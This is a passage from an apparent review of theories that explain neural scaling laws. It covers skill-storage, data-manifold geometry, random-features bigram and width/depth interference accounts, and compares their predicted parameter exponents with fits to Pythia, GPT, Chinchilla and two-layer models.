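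The skills theory explains this by storage capacity, because a larger model has room for rarer facts and rules. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* extends the theory to cases where parameters and data are both limited. Repeated passes over the same text don't add examples of new skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available. Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 for Pythia models without including a loss floor, although their formula has one. Barkeshli and colleagues found that including the floor nearly doubles the exponent.

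Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive a similar limit on capacity for a model that predicts each token from only the previous one, using fixed random vectors of limited width. The excess loss depends on the width, the vocabulary size and how unequal the token frequencies are. The predicted curves closely match experiments on two text collections.

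Sharma and Kaplan (2020) offer another explanation, based on geometry, in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. They suppose that a network represents its inputs as points in a d-dimensional space and uses its parameters to divide that space into regions. With N regions, each has a width proportional to N^(−1/d). A straight-line approximation within each region has an error proportional to the width squared, and the excess loss is proportional to the square of that error. The parameter exponent is therefore about 4/d, or higher if the pattern is unusually simple.

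This worked well for artificial tasks in which Sharma and Kaplan could control d. For GPT models, an exponent of 0.076 would require about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90. The theory's formula describes excess loss, so the exponent should come from a fit that includes a loss floor. That makes the mismatch larger, because the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.35 would require only 11 or 12 dimensions. Language may break into simpler parts that a model can learn separately, which would permit a higher exponent, but then the measured dimension would be of little use for predicting the exponent.

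Bahri and colleagues also derive scaling laws from the geometry of the data. Barkeshli and colleagues doubt that these explanations apply to their random walks, which have no obvious continuous space to divide. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* presents a model in which data can split into many separate tasks of unequal size or form one large connected space. The skills theory could therefore apply to some data and the geometric theory to other data.

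Liu and Gore instead expect a parameter exponent of 1/3 for any ordinary text, as long as the model's width and depth are in good proportion. They argue that models store more features than they have dimensions, which causes interference proportional to 1/width. They also argue that layers reduce error by averaging, which leaves an error proportional to 1/depth.

Barkeshli and colleagues' two-layer models partly test the rule that error is proportional to 1/width. Because depth is fixed, the embedding parameters grow in proportion to width and the other parameters grow as its square. The parameter counts include both, so the rule predicts a parameter exponent between 0.5 and 1. The exponent was 0.98 for bigram text and 0.50 for web pages, but only 0.35 for web pages with the more standard training method. The rule may not apply to such shallow models, but in these experiments the parameter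 exponent changed with both the text and the training method.
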